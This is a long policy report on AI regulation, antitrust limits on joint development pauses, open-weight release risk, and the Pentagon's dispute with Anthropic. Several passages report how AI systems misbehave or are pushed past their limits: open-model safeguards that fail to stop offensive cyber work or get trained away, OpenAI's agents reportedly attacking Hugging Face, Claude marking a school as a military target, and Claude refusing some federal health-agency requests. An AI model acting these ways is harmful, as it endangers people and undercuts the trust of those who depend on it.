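In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when companies shape rules to suit themselves, often at the expense of smaller competitors. By August 2026, according to Fortune (2026), Sacks was saying that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that license drivers. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, made a similar objection to the November proposals. He argued that even rules that apply only to frontier developers let companies that can afford large legal teams write them and keep newcomers out.

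Amodei had already addressed the general charge of regulatory capture in a post on X, which The Code archived. He wrote that the effect of regulation depends on its content, and that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage. He added that fair institutions can spread power more widely, much as courts protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does. His November proposals would exempt smaller companies altogether.

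Both sides are partly right, because some rules favor the leader and others favor challengers. An audit costs roughly the same for every company, so it burdens smaller ones more. If it costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $20 billion but 10% for one earning $200 million that has just reached the frontier. A waiting period for models much more capable than existing ones helps challengers, because the leader has to wait while they catch up. Fixed capability thresholds could hurt challengers most, if the leader has already passed a threshold when the law takes effect and everyone behind it has to stop there.

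Le Pogam was also worried about the regulator. He complained that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI, but not about aligning the officials who could shut it down. The libertarian Cato Institute shares this fear in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, which calls for a clear threshold for government action and a hearing before a judge. The paper cites a draft that Anthropic showed to lawmakers, which defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage. A threshold like this gives officials less room to punish a company they dislike, but someone still has to judge in advance whether a model could cause that much harm.

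### How competition law limits agreements

Companies could agree to slow down without waiting for a new law, but that agreement might be illegal. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, "per se", meaning without considering any justification. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement by competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

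Safety might fail as a defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might treat AI more leniently, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had bought nothing from the companies. But a cautious company lawyer would also consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

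The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange a pause. Felstead considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, and if a model fails, its developer and others working on similar models stop work on them. If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, the scheme raises little concern, because Section 1 requires an agreement. A formal agreement to pause carries the greatest risk. Separate contracts between each developer and the same auditor are easier to defend, although one company's failed test still stops another's product.

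The law therefore discourages some arrangements that could make restraint last. Rivals are more likely to keep to a pause if they make firm commitments, share test results, verify compliance and penalise cheating. Each of these would also help a plaintiff prove that an unlawful agreement existed. Holland & Knight suggest that courts would view companies more favourably if they jointly funded safety research while each set its own development schedule. That could speed up safety work, but it wouldn't assure anyone that a rival had slowed down.

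Similar doubts could arise in Europe. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. That agreement held back a technology that would have protected the public. If AI companies agreed to hold back one that might endanger the public, a regulator would still have to decide whether that difference excuses rivals for limiting technical progress together.

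On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in an American court, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They allege that the companies agreed to slow development and so made paid subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own. Their main evidence is the employees' letter and the chief executives' public replies to Amodei on 12 September. Under the Supreme Court's 2007 ruling in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, plaintiffs must allege more than parallel behaviour to suggest an agreement, so public support for the same essay may not be enough.

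Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that companies didn't need to wait for an exemption to start reassuring one another. In October, however, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican critic of the companies, had already said that "there is no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. An article in Lawfare suggests a more limited solution, based on an existing exemption that lets companies share information about cyberattacks.

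A law requiring every frontier developer to stop at a given capability threshold would remove most of the antitrust problem, because companies obeying a statute are not conspiring. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and that their leaders have supported calls for AI legislation. President Trump, who has dismissed calls for regulation, could veto any bill they pass, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each house.

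## Open-weight releases and the power of one developer to act for all

A law that made every frontier developer stop at the same threshold couldn't recall models whose weights are already public. The restraint described so far came mostly from companies that keep their weights private. Its effect depends partly on developers who publish theirs, since any one of them can make a capability available to everyone.

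### What a developer gives up

A company that sells access to a model runs it on its own servers, so it can watch for misuse, filter requests, ban customers, fix safeguards that fail and withdraw the model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights. People can run their copies on private machines that nobody monitors.

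The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests before release, but users who have the weights can often undo this training easily. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) makes the same point about a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI tested how well the model resisted misuse through prompts alone, so its results are a lower bound on what a determined user could get out of it.

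### The unilateralist's curse

Nobody can recall published weights, so one mistaken release is enough to make a harmful model permanently available. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) describes the general problem, in which several agents care only about the common good and each can take an action that affects them all. If each acts on its own judgement, someone will take the action more often than is best for the group. The more agents can act alone, the more likely it is that one of them will misjudge the action and take it.

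*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with the winner's curse, a similar effect in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Likewise, the first developer to publish a borderline model is likely to be one that underestimated its danger.

Suppose a release would do more harm than good, and each developer has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If n developers judge independently, the chance that at least one releases is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. The table compares this with two cases in which their mistakes are linked. In the "partly shared" column, evidence they all rely on has a 5% chance of misleading every developer, and the rest of each developer's 10% comes from its own errors.

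| Developers | Independent errors | Partly shared errors | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 28% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 68% | 10% |

Developers read the same research and use many of the same benchmarks, so figures that assume they err independently probably overstate the effect of adding one more developer. If better evidence from a joint test halved each developer's chance of error to 5%, the risk with five independent developers would fall from 41% to 23%. If each developer's chance of error stayed at 10% but the five took a majority vote and all kept to the result, the risk would fall to 0.9%.

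Effective Altruism Concepts' *Unilateralist's curse* lists three remedies: such group decisions, deliberation before acting, and a norm of deferring to others. The journal version of the original paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), argues for a principle that would discourage acting alone.

A developer can also correct for the unilateralist's curse on its own, as the LessWrong post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* points out. Suppose a release is as likely to be safe as dangerous, and five developers independently judge it, each with a 90% chance of being correct. If one developer thinks the release is safe and knows the other four disagree, it should put its chance of being right at about 1 in 730. But it has to know what the others think, and their conduct is a poor guide, because a company may keep its weights secret only to make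 money by selling access.

The same arithmetic applies to needless caution. If any one of five parties can veto a safe release, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous, they will block it 41% of the time. Twenty parties would block it 88% of the time. Requiring every regulator, auditor and rival to agree would prevent many good releases along with the bad ones. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, another online post, objects to the principle of conformity on historical grounds, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record doesn't support it.

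One reason to lean towards caution with open weights is that a developer can't take back a published model, but can still publish one that it wrongly withheld. Waiting has drawbacks too, but they are easier to limit.

The curse also assumes good intentions. A developer that publishes to win customers may release a model despite having doubts, which makes a harmful release more likely than the table suggests. But only developers with a sufficiently capable model can make the mistake, and at first there are few of them.

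### How long restraint keeps a capability scarce

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Its estimate the previous October was three months. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, the four-month gap was about as large as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

In July AISI put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months on cyber tasks for GLM-5.3, the leading open model in October. The two organisations use different tests, so the figures don't show that the gap widened again over the summer.

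Some of the shorter estimates of how far open models lag may be too low. CAISI (2026) placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind across five fields, although it looked only about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report. CAISI fixed its tests in advance and included unpublished ones, which are harder for a developer to train for. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

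The lag between closed and open-weight models limits what closed developers can achieve by withholding a capability. Suppose they all reach a dangerous capability in January and agree to keep it private. If open-weight developers are six months behind and keep up their pace, anyone can download a model with that capability in July. The agreement gives defenders six months to repair their software, a period AISI calls preparation time. Extending the agreement to two years would give defenders no more time unless open-weight developers joined it.

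The real period of scarcity could be longer than these lags, which are measured between public releases. A company that keeps a finished model private for months has a bigger lead than the lag indicates. Some Chinese developers also learn from the outputs of American models, so a halt at the frontier might slow them down.

Capabilities don't spread at an even rate either. Two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made unusually large jumps in cyber capability in April 2026, and AISI cautioned that its estimate doesn't predict when open models will match them. A lag of four to seven months would put that between August and November. In July the best open model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, was still well short. When AISI and CAISI jointly tested it, it never gained full control of the target program in 41 attempts to develop an attack, whereas the strongest closed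 models did so in 20 on average (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

By 29 October, Epoch AI had found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. This suggests that defenders had months rather than years to use their head start, though the finding covers only one kind of attack on one program and doesn't prove that GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos Preview.

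### What open-weight developers publish about safety

Few open models come with published safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies and found published safety tests for 3.6% of them, or about 31, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno. A company may test a model without publishing the results, but then outsiders can't check them. A count of this kind can also include many minor versions.

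Meta and Nvidia have published frontier safety policies, but Mistral and Zhipu, as noted earlier, had not. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi did not sign the Seoul commitments, which call for such policies. A policy describes what a company intends to do, so it can't replace test results on a particular model.

Three of the Chinese developers can be compared more closely because the British and American institutes tested their models in 2026. Alongside those test results, the table lists what the companies have done themselves, as reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) and *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* ("DeepSeek publishes AI risk management policy; open release of its strongest models faces stricter review") (Liu, 2026).

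| Developer | Its own steps | Government tests of its safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Published a risk policy in December 2026, under which it tests models without the filters used on its own service | AISI: V4-Pro occasionally refused cyber tasks, but this hardly hindered testers |
| Moonshot | Reduced the offensive cyber ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro | UK AISI and CAISI: Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent offensive cyber work |
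| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Reported no cyber, agent-security or safeguard results for GLM-5.2; reviewed security and warned affected organisations before releasing GLM-5.3 | CAISI: GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but none of ten tasks in developing attacks |

GLM-5.2 refused plainly malicious requests but did similar work when nothing in the wording revealed a bad purpose. It answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models CAISI tested, though less often than other Chinese ones. It resisted hijacking attempts better than other open models.

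Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on its own service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published their findings on 23 July, when Moonshot could still have decided to withhold the weights. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot released them. Neither institute could have stopped a Chinese company, and Moonshot may have thought the model was far enough behind the frontier to justify the release.

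Such timely testing is unusual. A former head of AI diplomacy at the US State Department recalls in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the government for months. The White House's voluntary review of cyber risk reportedly leaves out open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

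### The case for publishing weights

Those tests also show a benefit of openness, because CAISI could download GLM-5.2 and run it on its own servers without Z.ai's cooperation. Z.ai had placed the model roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in capability, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished software test. With the weights, researchers can also examine a model's inner workings and repeat one another's experiments on exactly the same system. AISI relies on open models for some of its safety research. A closed developer can refuse such access or grant it only on terms that suit the company.

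Open-weight models also help defenders. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July. An organisation under attack can run an open model on confidential records without sending them to another company, and no supplier can cut off its access partway through. Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. If he is right, whoever adapts faster benefits first, and hospitals may need someone else to build defences with the model for them.

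Open models also make customers less dependent on a few firms, because no provider can alter or retire a model that a customer already holds. DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025 under a licence that permits commercial use and modification, so businesses could run it on their own machines and cloud companies could sell access independently of DeepSeek. This competition puts downward pressure on prices. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable OpenAI model on five of seven benchmarks. People who fear concentrated power more than misuse see capable open models as a safeguard, because no company or government can switch them off.

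These benefits are strongest when a model is useful and its dangerous capabilities are already widespread or easy to defend against, and weaker when releasing the model gives attackers new capabilities.

### How much harm an open model adds

Marginal risk is the harm that an open model adds beyond what people could already do with other models, existing tools and their own skills. Reports of misuse give only partial evidence of it. Ding and Anderson write that researchers at the security company CrowdStrike found hackers using DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. The hackers evidently found the model useful, but some might have succeeded with another tool.

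A weaker model can still add to marginal risk if it makes attacks much cheaper. AISI estimated that a long simulated network attack costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro also got less far into the network, so its low cost per attempt doesn't necessarily mean a low cost per successful attack. But a criminal can make about seventy attempts with it for the price of one with Opus 4.6, and no company monitors them.

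The evidence is weaker in biology. CAISI measured how often GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct, so its results can't show how much the model would help someone make a biological weapon. A controlled trial that gave some participants an open model and others only existing tools would be much more informative.

Even a perfect measurement of what one release adds could mislead, because each release changes the baseline for the next. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3 about six weeks after GLM-5.2. In the joint test, K3 scored 32% at developing attacks, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, and completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, compared with 11. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, against a network with no active defenders. K3 added a moderate amount of capability over GLM-5.2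 and then became the new baseline. A series of such releases could make a very dangerous capability public even if no single release seemed to add much.

### Staged release and capability thresholds

A developer can release a model in stages, first offering it through its own service or to selected testers, then publishing the weights only if no serious problem appears. It can still withdraw the model during the first stage. Moonshot planned to release K3's weights eleven days after launching the model, which was enough time for two governments to run tests but not for defenders to repair much software. Z.ai used the time before GLM-5.3's release to alert organisations to weaknesses in their systems. The interval is most valuable if the developer has said beforehand which results would stop it from publishing the weights.

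Capability thresholds can supply that rule. DeepSeek's policy assesses each model separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and sorts it into one of three levels, as Liu describes:

- L1 models are weaker in a given field than the best open-weight model. DeepSeek may publish them once they pass the relevant safety assessments.
- L2 models match or beat the best open model but fall short of the closed frontier. They need further risk analysis, protective measures and the approval of an internal ethics committee.
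- L3 models match or beat the closed frontier. DeepSeek will publish their weights only if it has documented a sufficient margin of safety.

DeepSeek is also considering staged release for L2 models, according to the business site Inc. Russia. If an L3 model lacks the required margin, the company can delay it, release another version instead or restrict some of its abilities. It assesses access through its own service separately from the release of weights, so it could sell access to a model while keeping the weights private.

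The first two levels are based on marginal risk, so a model's level can change when other developers release models. If Moonshot published a stronger model tomorrow, a DeepSeek model could drop from L2 to L1 without becoming any safer. A safety framework from August 2025, archived by METR, has a similar feature. It requires strong protection for unreleased weights but exempts models less capable than an open-weight model already on the market. One careless release can therefore relax the rules for other developers, much as it could under OpenAI's competitor clause. Thresholds based only on a model's own capabilities would avoid this, but a developer might then withhold a model that adds almost no risk beyond that of models already available.

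DeepSeek also judges its own releases. Its ethics committee has at least seven members from the company's management, safety, legal, product and other teams, and invites outside experts only when it sees a need. According to Actualno, DeepSeek says its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement. Such a committee may reduce the company's chance of error, but it doesn't remove the curse, because another developer can still publish what DeepSeek holds back.

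A government could make one decision for all the developers it regulates. In October China's commerce ministry proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Models it considers "world-leading" could also face limits abroad. A single gatekeeper prevents one Chinese developer from releasing a model that the others would withhold, but the gatekeeper's own mistakes then affect all of them. The gatekeeper also has to act before a model is published. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints.

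By November, Alibaba had withheld the weights of its newest flagship Qwen model, and Tencent, like Moonshot, had reduced its latest model's offensive abilities before release. DeepSeek's policy followed in December. These companies had competed by giving their models away. All four acted after the ministry announced its plan, so they may have been preparing for a ban that would bind everyone rather than following their rivals' example.

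## Military buyers and the limits set by AI suppliers

China's proposed export ban would restrict what its developers may send abroad. But governments buying AI for their own armed forces often want a model with fewer restrictions than the public version.

Armed forces want a model that no supplier can restrict and that won't refuse orders in a crisis. They also keep their plans secret, so a supplier can't watch for misuse as it does with other customers. They judge a system by how it performs against an enemy trying to defeat it, which a supplier's safety tests may not measure.

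These aims came into conflict in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) use its model Claude for every lawful purpose.

### What each side demanded

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest public account of the dispute. In it, Judge Rita Lin set out the uncontested facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms of use for these agencies were looser than those for the public. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025 the department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

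That autumn the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put a similar clause into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. It also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

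The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. So the disagreement was largely about who sets the limits. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated for him, said the company's leaders had suggested that the department call them in real time whenever it needed an exception. Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular operation, and it offered to help the department move to another supplier.

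### Sanctions and two rulings

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he threatened either to designate the company a "supply chain risk" or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Judge Lin noted that these threats contradict each other, since the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

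Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave the military up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, and he designated the company a supply chain risk on 3 March. The next day Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. The government later conceded in court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a note from the law firm Wiley.

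Hegseth had acted under two laws, and Anthropic challenged him in two courts, which reached opposite results.

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the government acted | To punish a critic | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
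| Result | Designation unlawful and blocked | Designation upheld by two votes to one |

Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the appeals court applied a broader law than the California court did, so the department didn't need to show that Anthropic meant any harm. The dissenting judge thought the department did need to show this, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The appeals court did not say that the California court had misread the narrower law.

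The courts also weighed the same events differently. Claude had refused some requests from a federal health agency, and the appeals court accepted this as a reason to fear that it would refuse requests in combat. Judge Lin gave the episode little weight because the agency had been using the commercial version and Anthropic had helped fix the problem. She also found that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it. The appeals court thought it was enough that the company trains the model and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

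Both sides relied on AI's unpredictability. Anthropic cited it as a reason to limit what Claude does. Two appeals judges suggested at a hearing in May that it also helped to justify excluding Claude, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports. But the government had conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, so unpredictability alone would be an equally strong reason to exclude the models that replaced Claude.

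On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. Meanwhile, the department can keep Anthropic out of its contracts. In September, it was preparing to move all classified work off Claude by October (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

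Other parts of the government still want Anthropic's technology. *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* ("Anthropic's Claude enters the US government cloud and immediately finds 129,000 vulnerabilities", unwire.hk, 1 December 2026) reported that vetted public-sector security teams could now use Claude Mythos 5.2. Organisations in an earlier pilot had reported at least 129,000 confirmed software flaws in four months, though Anthropic did not say how serious they were or how many had been fixed.

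The company says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business. It still raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* ("The conflict between the Pentagon and the company that develops Claude"). A supplier that depended on military contracts would have taken a greater risk by refusing.

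### What rival suppliers accepted

OpenAI agreed terms for classified use on 27 February, the day of the sanctions. Altman later called the deal "definitely rushed". Within days, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clause under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance", according to Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026). Altman said intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency could not use the service unless the contract was changed again.

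DW reports that in May the department signed agreements for its classified networks with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection, a start-up that makes open models. Emirates 24|7's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX* reports that one supplier said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations.

| Supplier | Classified work | Limits on public record |
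|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Excluded | Insisted on bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare |
| OpenAI | Accepted | By its own account, no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions |
| Google and xAI (now part of SpaceX) | Accepted | No oversight section in the contract papers released so far |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Reflection | Accepted | Little known |

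Google and xAI may have accepted limits that the table doesn't show. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) is based on more than 400 pages that the outlet obtained through a lawsuit, but in September it was still waiting for the other companies' classified-network agreements. OpenAI's contract has a section on "System Oversight", but the government blacked it out completely. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that other documents include a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the department both said that this was a draft and that the final contract contained no such term.

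OpenAI's limits closely resemble the ones the department punished Anthropic for, but OpenAI's ban on intentional surveillance doesn't cover a model that collects more than its user intended, which was one of Anthropic's worries. OpenAI argues that its limits are easier to enforce than Anthropic's because OpenAI's models run only in the cloud, alongside its own safety systems, and not on equipment in the field. Amodei told his staff that the arrangement was "safety theater". Outsiders can't judge who is right without seeing the full contract.

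### Can a buyer bargain safety limits down?

In theory, a buyer with several suppliers can demand more from each. Suppose, with invented figures, that a supplier's limits rule out uses worth $50 million a year to an armed force. If replacing the supplier would cost $200 million a year, the force will accept the limits. If rivals offer similar models and replacing the supplier would cost only $20 million a year, the force will switch, and a supplier that foresees this may drop its limits first.

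Hegseth made this argument himself in February, when he told Anthropic that he "had many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI signed three days later and six more suppliers had followed by May, so the refusal did not stop the department from getting the AI it wanted.

If OpenAI's account of its contract is accurate, however, competition did not remove every limit. Claude was also hard to replace. The Intercept cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that US forces used Claude to identify targets in Iran despite the ban. News reports in April said the National Security Agency had begun to use Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. A supplier with a capability its rivals lack seems to keep some bargaining power.

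A monopolist might not have protected the limits either. Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic under the Defense Production Act, and a government that depended on a single supplier would have had more reason to carry out such a threat. Having many suppliers makes it easier for a government to switch to another, but its legal power to compel a company doesn't depend on how many there are.

Suppliers could resist more effectively if they all insisted on the same limits, but a military buyer needs only one adequate supplier to drop them. If each of seven suppliers had an 80% chance of keeping the limits and they decided independently, the chance that all seven would keep them is only 21%. An armed force could also run an open-weight model on its own machines, where no supplier could monitor its use.

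Other AI companies and their employees showed some solidarity with Anthropic in 2026. OpenAI says it asked the Department of War to offer OpenAI's terms to every AI company and to settle with Anthropic. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, but both companies still took the department's contracts. A formal agreement among AI companies not to sell to the military would also raise the competition-law problems that make a joint pause risky.

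The September ruling makes refusal riskier for suppliers. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the government might now use the same power against other American suppliers whose limits conflict with its needs. A law that restricted the armed forces themselves would avoid this problem, because it would apply whichever supplier they chose. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

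### Who should decide?

The case for the government rests on accountability, since voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that a military can't plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. Companies also change their policies when it suits them. OpenAI banned military use of its models until 2024, and Google dropped a similar restriction on weapons and surveillance in 2025.

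Suppliers have the strongest case for a limit when it reflects a known weakness in their product. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* describes a test by the evaluation firm Vals AI, in which researchers asked models to mark military targets in satellite photographs of Minab, Iran, where a school stands beside a military compound. US missiles had reportedly hit the school on 28 February, killing more than 150 people. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in 69% of its answers, while OpenAI's three models never did.

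This result supports Anthropic's claim that its models are not ready to choose targets, but weakens the case for relying on suppliers to control them. Anthropic forbids customers to build targeting software with Claude, yet the model marked targets when simply asked. The company called the findings "not acceptable". The test left out the human checks that a real operation should have, so it doesn't show how often such a mistake would lead to an attack.

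Anthropic's two limits deserve different treatment. Joint tests could help to show whether Claude is reliable enough for autonomous weapons, since that is partly a technical question. How much surveillance Americans should accept is a political question, and Congress is better placed to settle it than Anthropic or the officials who want to use the system. A company has no special authority on the matter, and those officials are poor judges of what the law allows, especially if they decide in secret.

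Judge Lin and Anthropic both accepted that the department may choose another supplier. Whether it may also punish a company for refusing is a harder question, because punishment could discourage other suppliers from admitting what their models do badly.

### Why classified use hides failures

Anthropic can't see what the military asks Claude. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores either. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether US forces had used Anthropic's tools in the strike on the Iranian school, he said he did not know.

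A supplier may therefore learn of a failure only if the military reports it. The 2025 contracts call for the department and each company to exchange information, including the company's forecasts of future risks. But a warning given to one supplier in secret may not reach the others. If five suppliers' models share a flaw, one public accident could alert all five, but in classified use each supplier might discover the flaw only after an accident with its own model. OpenAI has agreed to place engineers with military units. They may see failures firsthand, but they can't share classified details with colleagues who lack clearance.

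Even the military may not recognise some failures of its AI systems. If a commander accepts a model's bad recommendation, investigators may record the failure as human error. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that independent assessments would serve the public better than companies' own forecasts of risk. Assessors would need security clearance to study military failures, and permission to share at least the technical lessons.

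### Military use in other countries

Evidence about China's armed forces comes mainly from procurement notices, research papers and company announcements. In October 2025 Reuters reported finding a dozen notices from that year in which military units mentioned DeepSeek, and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. A notice shows what a unit wanted to buy, but not whether anyone delivered it or whether it works.

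Two claims about performance are weaker evidence, because neither shows how the systems would perform in war. The state-owned arms maker Norinco said that DeepSeek's model powered a vehicle that can carry out combat-support tasks by itself. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, work that would take human planners 48 hours.

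Reuters had reported a year earlier that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted Meta's Llama for military use, although Meta's licence prohibited this. An American supplier's limits therefore restrict the US government more than a foreign government that can download an open model.

Israel used American companies' technology to track targets in Gaza and Lebanon, according to Emirates 24|7, and the number of civilians killed there rose sharply. That raised fears that the tools had contributed to the deaths, but the rise alone doesn't show how much was due to AI and how much to commanders' orders.

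### What rules bind armed forces?

The main American policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012 and was last revised in 2023. It requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every attack, and the department can waive its review of new weapons in urgent cases. Anthropic's limit was therefore stricter than the policy. A secretary of defence can also change the policy without Congress.

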